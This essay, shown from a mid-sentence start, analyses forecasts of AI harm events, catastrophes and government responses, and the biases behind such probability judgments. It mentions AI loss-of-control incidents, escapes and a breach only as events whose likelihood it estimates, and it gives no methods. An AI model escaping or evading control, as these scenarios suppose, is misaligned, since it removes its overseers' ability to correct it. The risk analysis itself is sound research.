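superforecasters: 0.70 × 0.25 = 18% by 2031, and 0.70 × 0.50 = 35% by 2035.

The institute states the condition explicitly only for 2035. If the 2031 figure were unconditional, the experts' hazard would fall from about 5% a year before 2031 to 2% a year afterwards, which would be strange to expect of a technology that keeps getting more powerful. The products are approximate because multiplying two medians does not give the median of the individual forecasters' products.

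If each date means the end of that year, the experts' answers imply a hazard of about 3% a year until 2031, 5% a year from then until 2035, and 4% a year after that. These rates are well within the 1% to 8% range estimated for malfunctions from reactors, software and new technologies, although LEAP's question also covers misuse. One possible reason the hazard hardly grows is that the experts are unsure whether AI is dangerous at all. Each year without an incident would then make it more likely that AI is harmless, and this would offset the rising hazard in the case where it is dangerous.

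Forecasts on public sites were much higher in 2025, mostly for smaller events. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* covers events causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and its forecast rose from 75% in January 2025 to 80% that October. The forecast for a second version, with thresholds of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, rose from 25% in December 2024 to 40% in October 2025. Traders on Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, which counts each death as $10 million, gave a 71% chance of such an incident by the end of 2030.

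These prices are over a year old, so they don't reflect how forecasters responded to the events of 2026. The Manifold prices weren't very coherent even then. In July 2025 they implied that the chance of an incident, if none had happened earlier, would be 4% in 2029 and 36% in 2030. No theory of AI progress predicts a jump like that, and it probably appeared because few people were trading. In May, a more recent Manifold market with 26 traders, *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, put the chance of an uncontrolled AI doing more than $100 million of damage during 2026 at 25%.

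### Forecasts of a catastrophe

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts by AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which uses the four models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, with at most one per family. The first four were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 from Anthropic. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. According to *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the institute repeats this every week and publishes the unweighted median. With four models, that is the midpoint between the middle two, so a single extreme answer has little effect.

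On 10 September, the median forecast for the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.01% within a year, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Three months earlier, LEAP's experts had given lower figures of 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

The models may agree with each other because they learn from much the same text, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts would be. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared models with 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question. The middle 90% of estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8% among models and from 0% to 70% among researchers. The models named loss of control as the main cause in 88% of answers, whereas LEAP's forecasters,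 who were asked about a far smaller event, mostly expected infrastructure errors and cyberattacks.

AIRO also covers smaller harms, which matter more for a warning shot, but it adds up the harm from many incidents, so its forecasts can't serve as forecasts of a single harmful event. One of its thresholds is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage. Ordinary crime could reach such a total without any single event that alarms a government. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cybercrime in 2025, and LEAP's median expert expects $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031 even if AI progresses slowly. If losses rise evenly between those years, they would total about $217 billion from 2026 through 2031, though only part of this would be due to AI.

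The highest figures for catastrophe come from a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland questioned 272 experts about 24 AI risks in late 2025. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the experts gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if nobody takes new measures against them. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). With pragmatic, cost-effective measures, the experts still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

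MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses "catastrophic" in an unusually broad sense. Its examples are more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms or privacy. Harm that happened gradually over five years could qualify.

Even so, the Delphi numbers are hard to reconcile with LEAP's. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If they overlapped completely, it would still be 21.5%, the panel's figure for the risk most likely to be catastrophic. LEAP's experts gave 16% by 2031 to an event with the same damage threshold and a death threshold 20,000 times lower. The intangible harms must account for some of the gap, and the method probably accounts for more. MIT FutureTech explains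 that the Delphi experts had 100 points to spread over five levels of severity, the highest of which was catastrophic. Somebody who had no idea and spread the points evenly would give 20% to a catastrophe, close to the panel's highest figure.

### Why the numbers differ

| Forecast | Made in | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts / superforecasters / public | May–June 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 2050 | 62% / 70% / 35% |
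| LEAP experts / superforecasters, converted | May–June 2026 | As above | 2035 | 31% / 35% |
| LEAP experts / superforecasters, converted | May–June 2026 | As above | 2031 | 16% / 18% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2030; 2050 | 0.3%; 2% |
| AIRO, four AI models | September 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 2030; 2050 | 0.47%; 6% |
| Delphi study, 272 experts | Late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion, or intangible harm | 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |
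| Manifold | May 2026 | Loss of control, over $100 million | End of 2026 | 25% |
| Manifold | October 2025 | $1 billion, or 100 deaths | 2030 | 71% |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | Malfunction, 100 deaths or $1 billion | End of 2031 | 80% |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | Malfunction, 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | End of 2031 | 40% |
| LEAP experts and superforecasters | May–June 2026 | US, UK or EU restricts an AI release | 2030 | 50% |

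Much of the spread comes from how high each question's damage threshold is relative to its death threshold. Dividing the first by the second gives $2 billion per death for LEAP, $10 million for Manifold and the lower Metaculus question, and $100,000 for the Delphi study. A software failure that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would count under Manifold's question but fall far short of LEAP's damage threshold.

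That difference could explain why the lower Metaculus question stood at 80%. Any malfunction that kills 100 people would also meet LEAP's threshold, so the extra probability has to come from expensive events with few deaths. The historical record doesn't support a number that high. Software failures costing over $1 billion have happened about 0.08 times a year. Even if AI caused all of them from now on, the chance of at least one in the six years to the end of 2031 would be about 38%.

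The forecast on the other Metaculus question is 40%, more than twice LEAP's figure for 2031 and higher than its figure for 2035. The two groups of forecasters disagree, and the wording of the questions can't explain why. The Metaculus question requires more deaths and more damage than LEAP's and counts only malfunctions, so any event that satisfies it also satisfies LEAP's. The Metaculus figure came from 41 people who chose to answer, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to seek out such a question. LEAP's forecasters were recruited and had to answer the questions they were given, so their figure deserves more weight.

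The method of combining individual answers also affects the result. In 2024 the forecasting group Samotsvety published six members' probabilities of an AI calamity, which were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The group's combined figure was 9.7%, which matches the geometric mean of the odds. The median is 13% and the ordinary average is 17%. The 1,321 AI researchers had a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%. LEAP reports medians and the Delphi study reports averages, so the Delphi figures would probably be higher even if the two groups held identical opinions.

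None of the disaster forecasts in the table covers the change of policy or the point of no return. We can add both to LEAP's forecast by combining its hazard of about 4% a year with assumptions about each. If a harm event has a 20–50% chance of changing policy, the response lag is 17 months, and the median time to the point of no return is four years, then the chance of a warning shot in time is about 3–8%. LEAP's panel did not endorse the four-year median, and somebody who accepts it should probably also expect a higher hazard of accidents.

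One market, Manifold's *Will there be more than 1 year of more than 100 attributable*, does cover the order of events. Traders bet on whether AI agents will have killed 100 people more than a year before any event kills a billion. The market stood at 87% in April 2026, but this is very weak evidence because only five people had traded, and one of them wondered whether 100 scattered deaths from medical errors would count.

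### Forecasts of government action

LEAP also asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Experts and superforecasters both put the probability at 50% by 2030. The median expert gave 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected an early restriction pointed to EU powers that took effect in August 2026 and to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a later one thought companies' own restraint would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

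The US order of 12 June, which cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, came two days after the survey closed. It did not count, because the models were already public and the question requires a restriction on the release itself. According to an October article in Lawfare, the government later asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did so. That may not count either, because it was a request rather than an order. Under a strict reading, the question could remain unresolved long after the US government has begun to influence which models the public gets.

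LEAP's experts don't think governments need a disaster to restrict a model's release. They put the chance of a harm event by 2031 at about 16%, so at most 16 of the 50 percentage points they give to a restriction can come from cases in which a disaster happens first. At least 34 points must come from cases in which governments act without one. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from two questions. Restricting one release is also a much smaller step than slowing AI development, which the survey didn't ask about.

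Some forecasters gave a low probability to a global catastrophe because they expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules first. They had already assumed that warning shots would probably come and lead to effective rules, so a government that cited their low estimates as a reason to wait for a warning would be using circular reasoning.

Metaculus forecasters were less confident about the policy response. In Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), 22 forecasters put the chance that policy would still be insufficient after such a disaster at 69%. They gave a sufficient response a 31% chance, even after a disaster thousands of times larger than the smallest harm event.

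### How well people have predicted AI

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated what AI would be able to do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in a tournament on existential risk whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. On the logarithmic scoring rule, where lower is better, the superforecasters scored 3.8 and the experts 2.5, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.7.

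Something similar happened a year later. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems that year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. These are seven famous math problems, each with a $1 million prize. An AI-assisted proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November.

Astral Codex Ten reports two explanations for this pattern. One is bad luck. Events with a 5% probability do happen, and because AI abilities tend to advance together, a long list of misses may amount to only one. The other is that good forecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it slightly, which works well for elections and wars but badly for a technology like AI that improves exponentially.

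The second explanation seems better, because the forecasters of 2026 had seen the Olympiad result and still gave a similar event only a 5% chance. Extrapolating trends has not fully prevented such underestimates. The AI Futures Project works largely from trends and still thought this autumn's acceleration very unlikely.

### How well AI predicts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 it announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, looks up recent information and combines the answers of several models. A test for a difference in accuracy between this system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which is not evidence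 of a difference but doesn't prove that they are equally accurate. The institute also notes that it had to extrapolate how the superforecasters would do on newer questions, because they made their predictions in 2024.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects strongly in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although discussion and updating are essential to their method. It also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. ForecastBench supplies a price with some of its questions, and an earlier model's answers correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus (2026) checked this in August in *The copier line* and found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the price, and neither had the superforecasters.

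Good Judgment has a commercial interest here, but the point about copying matters for forecasting AI disasters. A system that does well by staying close to an efficient market has no good forecast to copy when the market is 26 people betting play money.

Newer contests give a similar result, so the complaint about old human forecasts matters less. Metaculus pits ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. An AI system won another Metaculus contest, which ended in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

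All these contests use questions that resolve within months. Astral Codex Ten describes several kinds of question on which AI may do much worse, and forecasting a warning shot involves most of them. One kind is the conditional forecast, such as the chance that policy changes after a disaster. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. People at the institute expect gradual improvement but think AI is still behind the best superforecasters on such questions.

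A forecaster has to hold other conditions fixed to find out whether a disaster would cause a policy or merely accompany it. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to assess but feasible for an AI. Nobody yet knows how well this works. The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

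Like human forecasters, AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress. According to the institute's staff, a model told to correct for this by assuming fast progress raises its answers to every question about AI without working out what would follow from that assumption.

### Whether misses about capability carry over to harm

If forecasters expected AI to be weaker than it is, they may also have expected it to do less harm. LEAP's scenario questions can be used to correct roughly for this. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% under slow progress, 1% under rapid progress and 0.3% overall. An expert with these forecasts who has since become convinced that progress will be rapid should roughly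 triple the overall figure, even if they still think a given level of AI would be just as dangerous as before.

LEAP did not publish a similar split for the smaller harm event. If the hazard of that event also tripled, the experts' 16% by 2031 would become about 40%. That correction is probably too large, because a faulty system in a hospital or a power grid can kill 50 people even if it is far less capable than the best humans. The chance of a harm event should therefore depend less on rapid progress than the chance of a global catastrophe does.

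The few harm forecasts that we can check have not been too low. In July 2025 Manifold's traders gave a 34% chance of a billion-dollar AI incident by the end of 2026, and by October they gave 25%. With less than four weeks left, no incident clearly qualifies for that market or for the one on a $100 million loss of control. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) resolved as no, with a final forecast of 0.4%, although being right just before a deadline is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

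In 2026 AI was more capable than most forecasters had expected, but it did no more harm than they had predicted. Companies may be slow to put new models in charge of anything dangerous, in which case the harm will come later. Or capability may matter less for harm than people assumed. One quiet year can't settle which explanation is right. If hazards of 4% and 20% a year seem equally likely at first, the chance of a year without a harm event is 96% with the lower hazard and 82% with the higher one, so after such a year the probability of the lower hazard rises only from 50% to 54%.

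AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that no validated method supports any estimate of the probability of human extinction, and that governments should not act on such estimates. One of its two authors still advises LEAP and considers the panel extremely valuable, because the objection applies to existential risk and not to forecasting in general. Forecasts of harm events fall between these two cases, because similar events such as software failures and cyberattacks have already happened, and there will probably be enough smaller incidents to show which forecasters to trust. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, considers it an advantage that AIRO forecasts smaller losses, because people can observe those losses and may learn something about the larger risks.

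Forecasters' record on AI capabilities bears more directly on when the point of no return will come than on when AI will cause harm. Forecasters who expected AI's progress in mathematics years too late may also expect the point of no return, after which a warning no longer helps, years too late. If so, correcting only the estimated hazard of a disaster would overstate the probability of a timely warning.

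## Errors in judging rare events from opinion

Errors in judging the probability of rare events can persist for a long time, and some are very large. Someone who gives an AI disaster a 3% chance when the right figure is 0.3% may never discover the mistake, because in most years no disaster happens under either probability. Forecasters who misjudged AI's progress in mathematics, by contrast, found out within a few years.

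### Percentages and odds

The largest known error comes from the format of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed members of the public alongside its 2022 tournament on existential risk. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. The institute then showed the same people a list of unlikely events with their true probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

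The new answers aren't necessarily better. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that when the institute removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it. They may only have meant that the risk is very small. The second survey changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell which change mattered more.

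Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried this on experts or superforecasters. In a comment under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one of its employees expected a weaker effect on both groups, because most of the experts had already formed careful views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems right, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still make an estimate 600 times smaller. Experienced officials can also be vague about small numbers. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

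People are too confident when they give very low probabilities. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes experiments in which people chose the more common of two causes of death and stated the odds that they were right. They were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 90% of the time when they gave odds of a million to 1 or more. A forecaster whose reasoning implies a risk of 0.01% should therefore allow for a mistake in the reasoning. If the reasoning has a 2% chance of being wrong, and the risk would then be 10%, the overall risk is about 0.2%, or twenty times the original estimate.

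The format probably matters less for a harm event, because the LEAP panel's experts gave 16% for 2031, and people are used to percentages of that size from weather forecasts. For rarer events, Karger suggests testing each format on questions with known answers, such as how often falling fridges kill people. An early experiment with a few hundred participants found that some formats produce more accurate answers. Until there are firmer results, surveys should ask in both formats and publish both medians.

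### What a list leaves out

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people to estimate how many of every 100 cases of a car not starting belonged to each branch of a fault tree. Some saw six named causes and an "other" branch for all remaining problems, and gave "other" 7.8%. Others saw a tree that left out three of the named causes. Those causes belonged under "other", so its share should have risen to 46.8%, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience did almost as badly. In a second study, people who saw the shorter tree also thought that starting failures of any kind were less likely. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who know more about a subject make smaller errors of this kind, but still don't fully correct for them.

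In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) propose as a general explanation that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events. Naming the parts of an event, which psychologists call unpacking, raises its judged probability, and naming the parts of the alternative lowers it.

Doctors make the same error. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 67-year-old heart attack patient to 52 expert physicians. Each physician judged the chance of one of four outcomes, ranging from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. All four were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. When medical students judged either the chance of survival or the chance of death in hospital, the two averages added up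 to 99%.

Judging risks one at a time would tend to inflate the estimate for each, which is a reason to distrust the Delphi study's high figures for separate AI risks. LEAP avoided this problem by asking a single yes-or-no question about a harm event. The question's short wording may instead have lowered estimates, if forecasters forgot some of the ways AI could kill 50 people.

Unpacking a possibility into specific cases can change decisions as well as probability estimates. Redelmeier and colleagues told medical students about a woman with a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it also named four other conditions, 32% did, although the patient was the same. Listing ten ways AI might cause a disaster could similarly increase support for precautions without adding evidence.

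As a remedy, Redelmeier and colleagues suggest describing all the possibilities in similar detail. A forecaster who lists cyberattacks, infrastructure errors and weapons should also list reasons a disaster might not happen, such as slow adoption in hospitals, human checks and better methods of control. The probabilities of the separate outcomes should then add up to 100%.

### Detailed stories and long chains

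Unpacking lists alternative ways an event could happen, so it can legitimately remind people of something they had missed. Adding a requirement can only make an event less likely, but people often judge the longer story more probable, an error called the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about the following year. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another group gave an average of 0.47% for a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a suspension.

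Readers can make the same mistake with AI scenarios. They can easily picture an AI agent corrupting a hospital's drug doses, 60 patients dying and Congress passing a licensing law six months later. This sequence may feel more likely than "a harm event leads to a new law", even though it is only one of many ways a harm event could lead to a new law.

The opposite error is to divide an event into many stages and multiply their probabilities, which can make the final estimate far too low. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave each about 50%, and arrived at roughly 2%. Trump's win doesn't by itself refute that forecast, but the method has a fault. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be well above 50%. People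 are also reluctant to give any stage 98%, so each extra stage lowers the total whether or not it is a real obstacle. Ten stages at 90% each give a total of 35%. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and the same objection applies to the chain of stages that gives 0.66% for warning shots.

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates uses a chain of conditional probabilities to estimate the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. When several people supply the probabilities for such a chain, each person's answers should be multiplied together before the results are averaged. The same applies to scenarios for the pace of AI progress. Suppose half of a panel gives each of six stages a 90% probability and the other half gives each 30%. Multiplying first gives 53% for one half and 0.07% for the other, which average to 27%. Averaging first gives 60% for each stage and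 a product of only 4.7%.

The resolution criteria show which error to worry about. If they require a detail, the forecaster has to multiply by its probability, given everything already assumed. If the detail only illustrates one route to the event, the forecaster has to add the probabilities of the other routes. A question about a warning shot requires the harm and the change of policy in the hospital story, but not the hospital or Congress. It also helps to estimate the probability of the whole event directly before building the chain. When the two estimates differ by a factor of ten, the cause is usually one of the stages.

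### Thresholds that nobody compares

A 2025 snapshot of Manifold's prices implied a 56% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 10,000 people before 2029, but only a 55% chance that one would kill at least 1,000. Any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000, so at least one price was wrong.

The one-point gap is the smaller part of the error. If the 55% is correct, the expected number of disasters above 1,000 deaths is about 0.8. The chance of at least one above 10,000 deaths would then be about 8% with a tail index of 1, and about 18% with an index of 0.6. The traders seem to have priced AI disasters in general, with little regard for the number of deaths.

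A trader could have made a certain profit from the inconsistency. Buying "yes" on 1,000 deaths for 55 and "no" on 10,000 for 44 costs 99, and at least one of the two pays 100. But traders had little reason to collect a gain of about 1% in play money that stays locked up for years, and most of the markets had fewer than 15 traders. Showing each forecaster all the thresholds on one page, and requiring answers that fall as the threshold rises, removes the inconsistency. Comparing the answers with a power law then shows how heavy a tail the forecaster has assumed.

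### After a frightening incident

People tend to judge an event as frequent if examples come easily to mind. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants thought accidents killed as many Americans as diseases did, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. Two newspapers on opposite coasts had printed over three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. People's estimates closely matched the number of deaths reported in the papers, even after the researchers allowed for true frequencies. However, the editors may have been following their readers' interests.

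Recent disasters affect people's judgment of risk the most. Sales of earthquake insurance rise sharply after an earthquake, then fall as memories fade. But people who live on flood plains also tend to prepare only for floods as bad as the last one. The Hugging Face breach could likewise lead forecasters to overestimate the chance of another breakout soon and underestimate the chance of one that kills people.

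A forecaster can check whether a reaction to an incident is too strong. Suppose they think the hazard of a harm event is equally likely to be 4% or 20% a year, an average of 12%. If a breach then occurs that was twice as likely in the high-hazard case, the probability of that case rises from one half to two thirds, and the average rises to about 15%. A forecaster who jumps to 30% has gone above the highest hazard they considered possible before the breach. They may have learned that their earlier range was too narrow, but they should be able to explain why. Overreactions are easier to notice if the forecaster writes down in advance how far each kind of incident would move the estimate.

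Near misses can have the opposite effect. Slovic and colleagues point out that bad drivers speed and tailgate on trip after trip without an accident, which convinces them that they are skilled. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found something similar in experiments with imaginary space missions. Participants judged a manager whose mission survived by luck much more kindly than one who had made the same decisions and been unlucky. People who knew of earlier lucky escapes were also more willing to take the risk again. In later work with colleagues, Dillon and Tinsley found that people became more careful when the account of a near miss stressed that a disaster had almost happened, and less careful when it stressed that a disaster had been avoided.

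A harmless escape by an AI is evidence about both how often AI systems escape and how often an escape does harm. Suppose a forecaster expects one escape a year and thinks that one in 20 causes a disaster, which gives a hazard of 0.05 disasters a year. Twenty harmless escapes then happen in a year. If the original estimate is treated as 20 imaginary cases with one disaster among them, adding the new escapes lowers the share that cause a disaster to one in 40. But if the forecaster now expects ten escapes a year, the hazard rises to 10/40, or 0.25 a year, five times the original figure. Treating the 20 escapes as proof of safety takes account of the fall in the share but ignores the rise in the number of escapes. Since many escapes repeat the same behaviour, even the fall in the share should be smaller than this calculation suggests.

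### Who answers, and what they gain

Opinions also depend on who gives them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor list several reasons why estimates of AI risk may be too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, which makes it easier to believe that AI could end the world. Among people who work on AI safety, a high "p(doom)", slang for one's probability of catastrophe, can be a sign of commitment. Forecasters overlap heavily with effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

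Differences in who replies can distort a survey's average. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers put a risk at 20% and the other 800 put it at 1%, so the true average is 4.8%. If 50% of the first group and 15% of the second reply, the survey gets 100 answers of 20% and 120 answers of 1%, which average 9.6%. A recruited panel such as LEAP's reduces this problem, though the organisers still choose whom to invite.

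Narayanan and Kapoor leave out the reasons why estimates might be too low. They argue that the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom, and such people usually cite high estimates. This reasoning doesn't apply to warning shots, because a high estimate of the probability of a survivable disaster can be used to justify waiting for one. An upward bias may therefore favour inaction.

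Markets on human extinction have a different distortion, because nobody could collect the winnings. In 2025 Manifold had two similar questions on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030. One stood at 5% and the other at 13%. Yudkowsky had written the second to close before anyone knew the answer, so its traders were betting on how the price would move, which removes the penalty for betting on extinction. But his question may also have attracted people who share his views, so the gap doesn't measure either effect on its own. A market on a harm event doesn't have this bias, because the winners would be alive to spend their money.

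Some forecasts are attempts to persuade. Harford notes that people make predictions to get attention or build a reputation, and gives the example of Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who heavily advertised his successes. An AI company's employee who gives a high p(doom) may be sincere, but the number also makes the company's product sound powerful. A lobbyist who opposes regulation benefits from a low one. Organisers can reduce these pressures by collecting forecasts privately before any discussion and paying for accuracy.

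The institute's 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts, for questions that will take decades to settle. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the published medians now give everyone an obvious number to copy. If extinction forecasts converge in the next tournament, copying could be the reason.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the logarithmic rule's infinite penalty for a mistaken 0% pushes estimates up, and they call it rational to choose the higher end of one's range. That goes too far, because the best expected score comes from reporting the average. Someone who is 90% sure that the chance is 0.01% and 10% sure that it is 5% does best by reporting 0.51%, which is about fifty times the most likely value and a tenth of the highest. The average is also the fair price for a bet. In a note, they accept that the rule rewards the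 average, but they think the median may be closer to what people mean by their true belief.

### Combining the answers

Suppose five forecasters put the chance of an event at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 40%. The median is 2% and the mean is 10.6%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability, which gives 2.7%. A government that acts on any risk above 5% would act if its adviser used the mean, but not if the adviser used either of the other methods.

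| Five forecasts | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10%, 40% | 2% | 10.6% | 2.7% |
| As above, but 90% instead of 40% | 2% | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| As above, but 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, with the 40% restored | 2% | 10.6% | 0.7% |

A single very high answer can dominate the mean, and a single very low one can dominate the geometric mean of odds. The median is barely affected by either, which protects it against careless or strategic answers but also loses information if someone who gives a high answer, such as 40%, knows something the others don't.

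The right method depends on why the forecasters disagree. If exactly one of the five has the right theory of AI and nobody knows which, the chance of the event is the average of the five probabilities, 10.6%. If they all have the same evidence and each misreads it by a random amount, the geometric mean of odds is more sensible, because the errors in the odds tend to cancel. *Dissolving AI Risk*, the forum version of Bates's essay, uses the geometric mean by default, though the comments include a concession that one can reasonably argue for the simple mean.

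Disagreement about AI disasters seems to come more from conflicting theories than from random error. Sceptics and worried experts in the institute's 2023 study discussed the risk for eight weeks and hardly converged. Disagreement of this kind favours using the mean, but only if all five theories deserve equal weight, and one person's 40% may rest on very little evidence. Publishing the individual forecasts is better than publishing any single average, because readers can then apply their own weights.

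### Why checking takes so long

A good record would help in choosing the weights, but rare events build up a record slowly. Suppose one forecaster says that a certain kind of event happens 3% of the time and another says 1%. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the results are under the first forecast than under the second. Each event that happens multiplies the ratio by 3, and each one that doesn't multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. If 3% is correct, the logarithm of the ratio grows on average by

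0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) = 0.0132

per question. To reach a ratio of 20, which is reasonably strong evidence, the logarithm has to reach ln 20, or 3.0. That takes about 230 independent questions. If 1% is correct, reaching the same strength of evidence in the other direction takes about 325. For a yearly hazard of a harm event, each year supplies one question, so these figures are centuries.

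The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations on the short-term questions in the 2022 tournament, which could easily be chance. Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) give slow feedback on accuracy as one reason ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to this subject.

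Better scoring rules don't solve this. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) points out that the Brier and logarithmic rules treat "yes" and "no" symmetrically, although missing an earthquake is very different from raising a false alarm. It offers an alternative score for a forecast q,

X ln q + 1 − q,

where X is 1 if the earthquake happens and 0 if not, and a higher score is better. If the true probability is p, the expected score is p ln q + 1 − q, which is highest at q = p, so honesty still pays. For small probabilities, though, this score separates two forecasters almost exactly as fast as the logarithmic one. The paper also finds no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different questions, so a good record on Metaculus can't be set directly against one from LEAP.

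Narayanan and Kapoor make the more extreme claim that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1%. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million questions to show with 95% confidence that the forecaster without that limit is better under the logarithmic rule, and around a trillion under the Brier rule.

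The conclusion depends heavily on the forecasters answering different sets of questions. If both answer the same ones, their scores are identical on every event with a probability above 1%, and most of the noise cancels. About 100,000 questions are then enough under either rule, and only the 1,000 or so about events rarer than 1% help distinguish the forecasters. A tester who asked only about such events would therefore need about 1,000 questions. That is still a lot, but insurance records and accident statistics could supply them. The result would show whether someone exaggerates small risks in general, though it might not carry over to AI.

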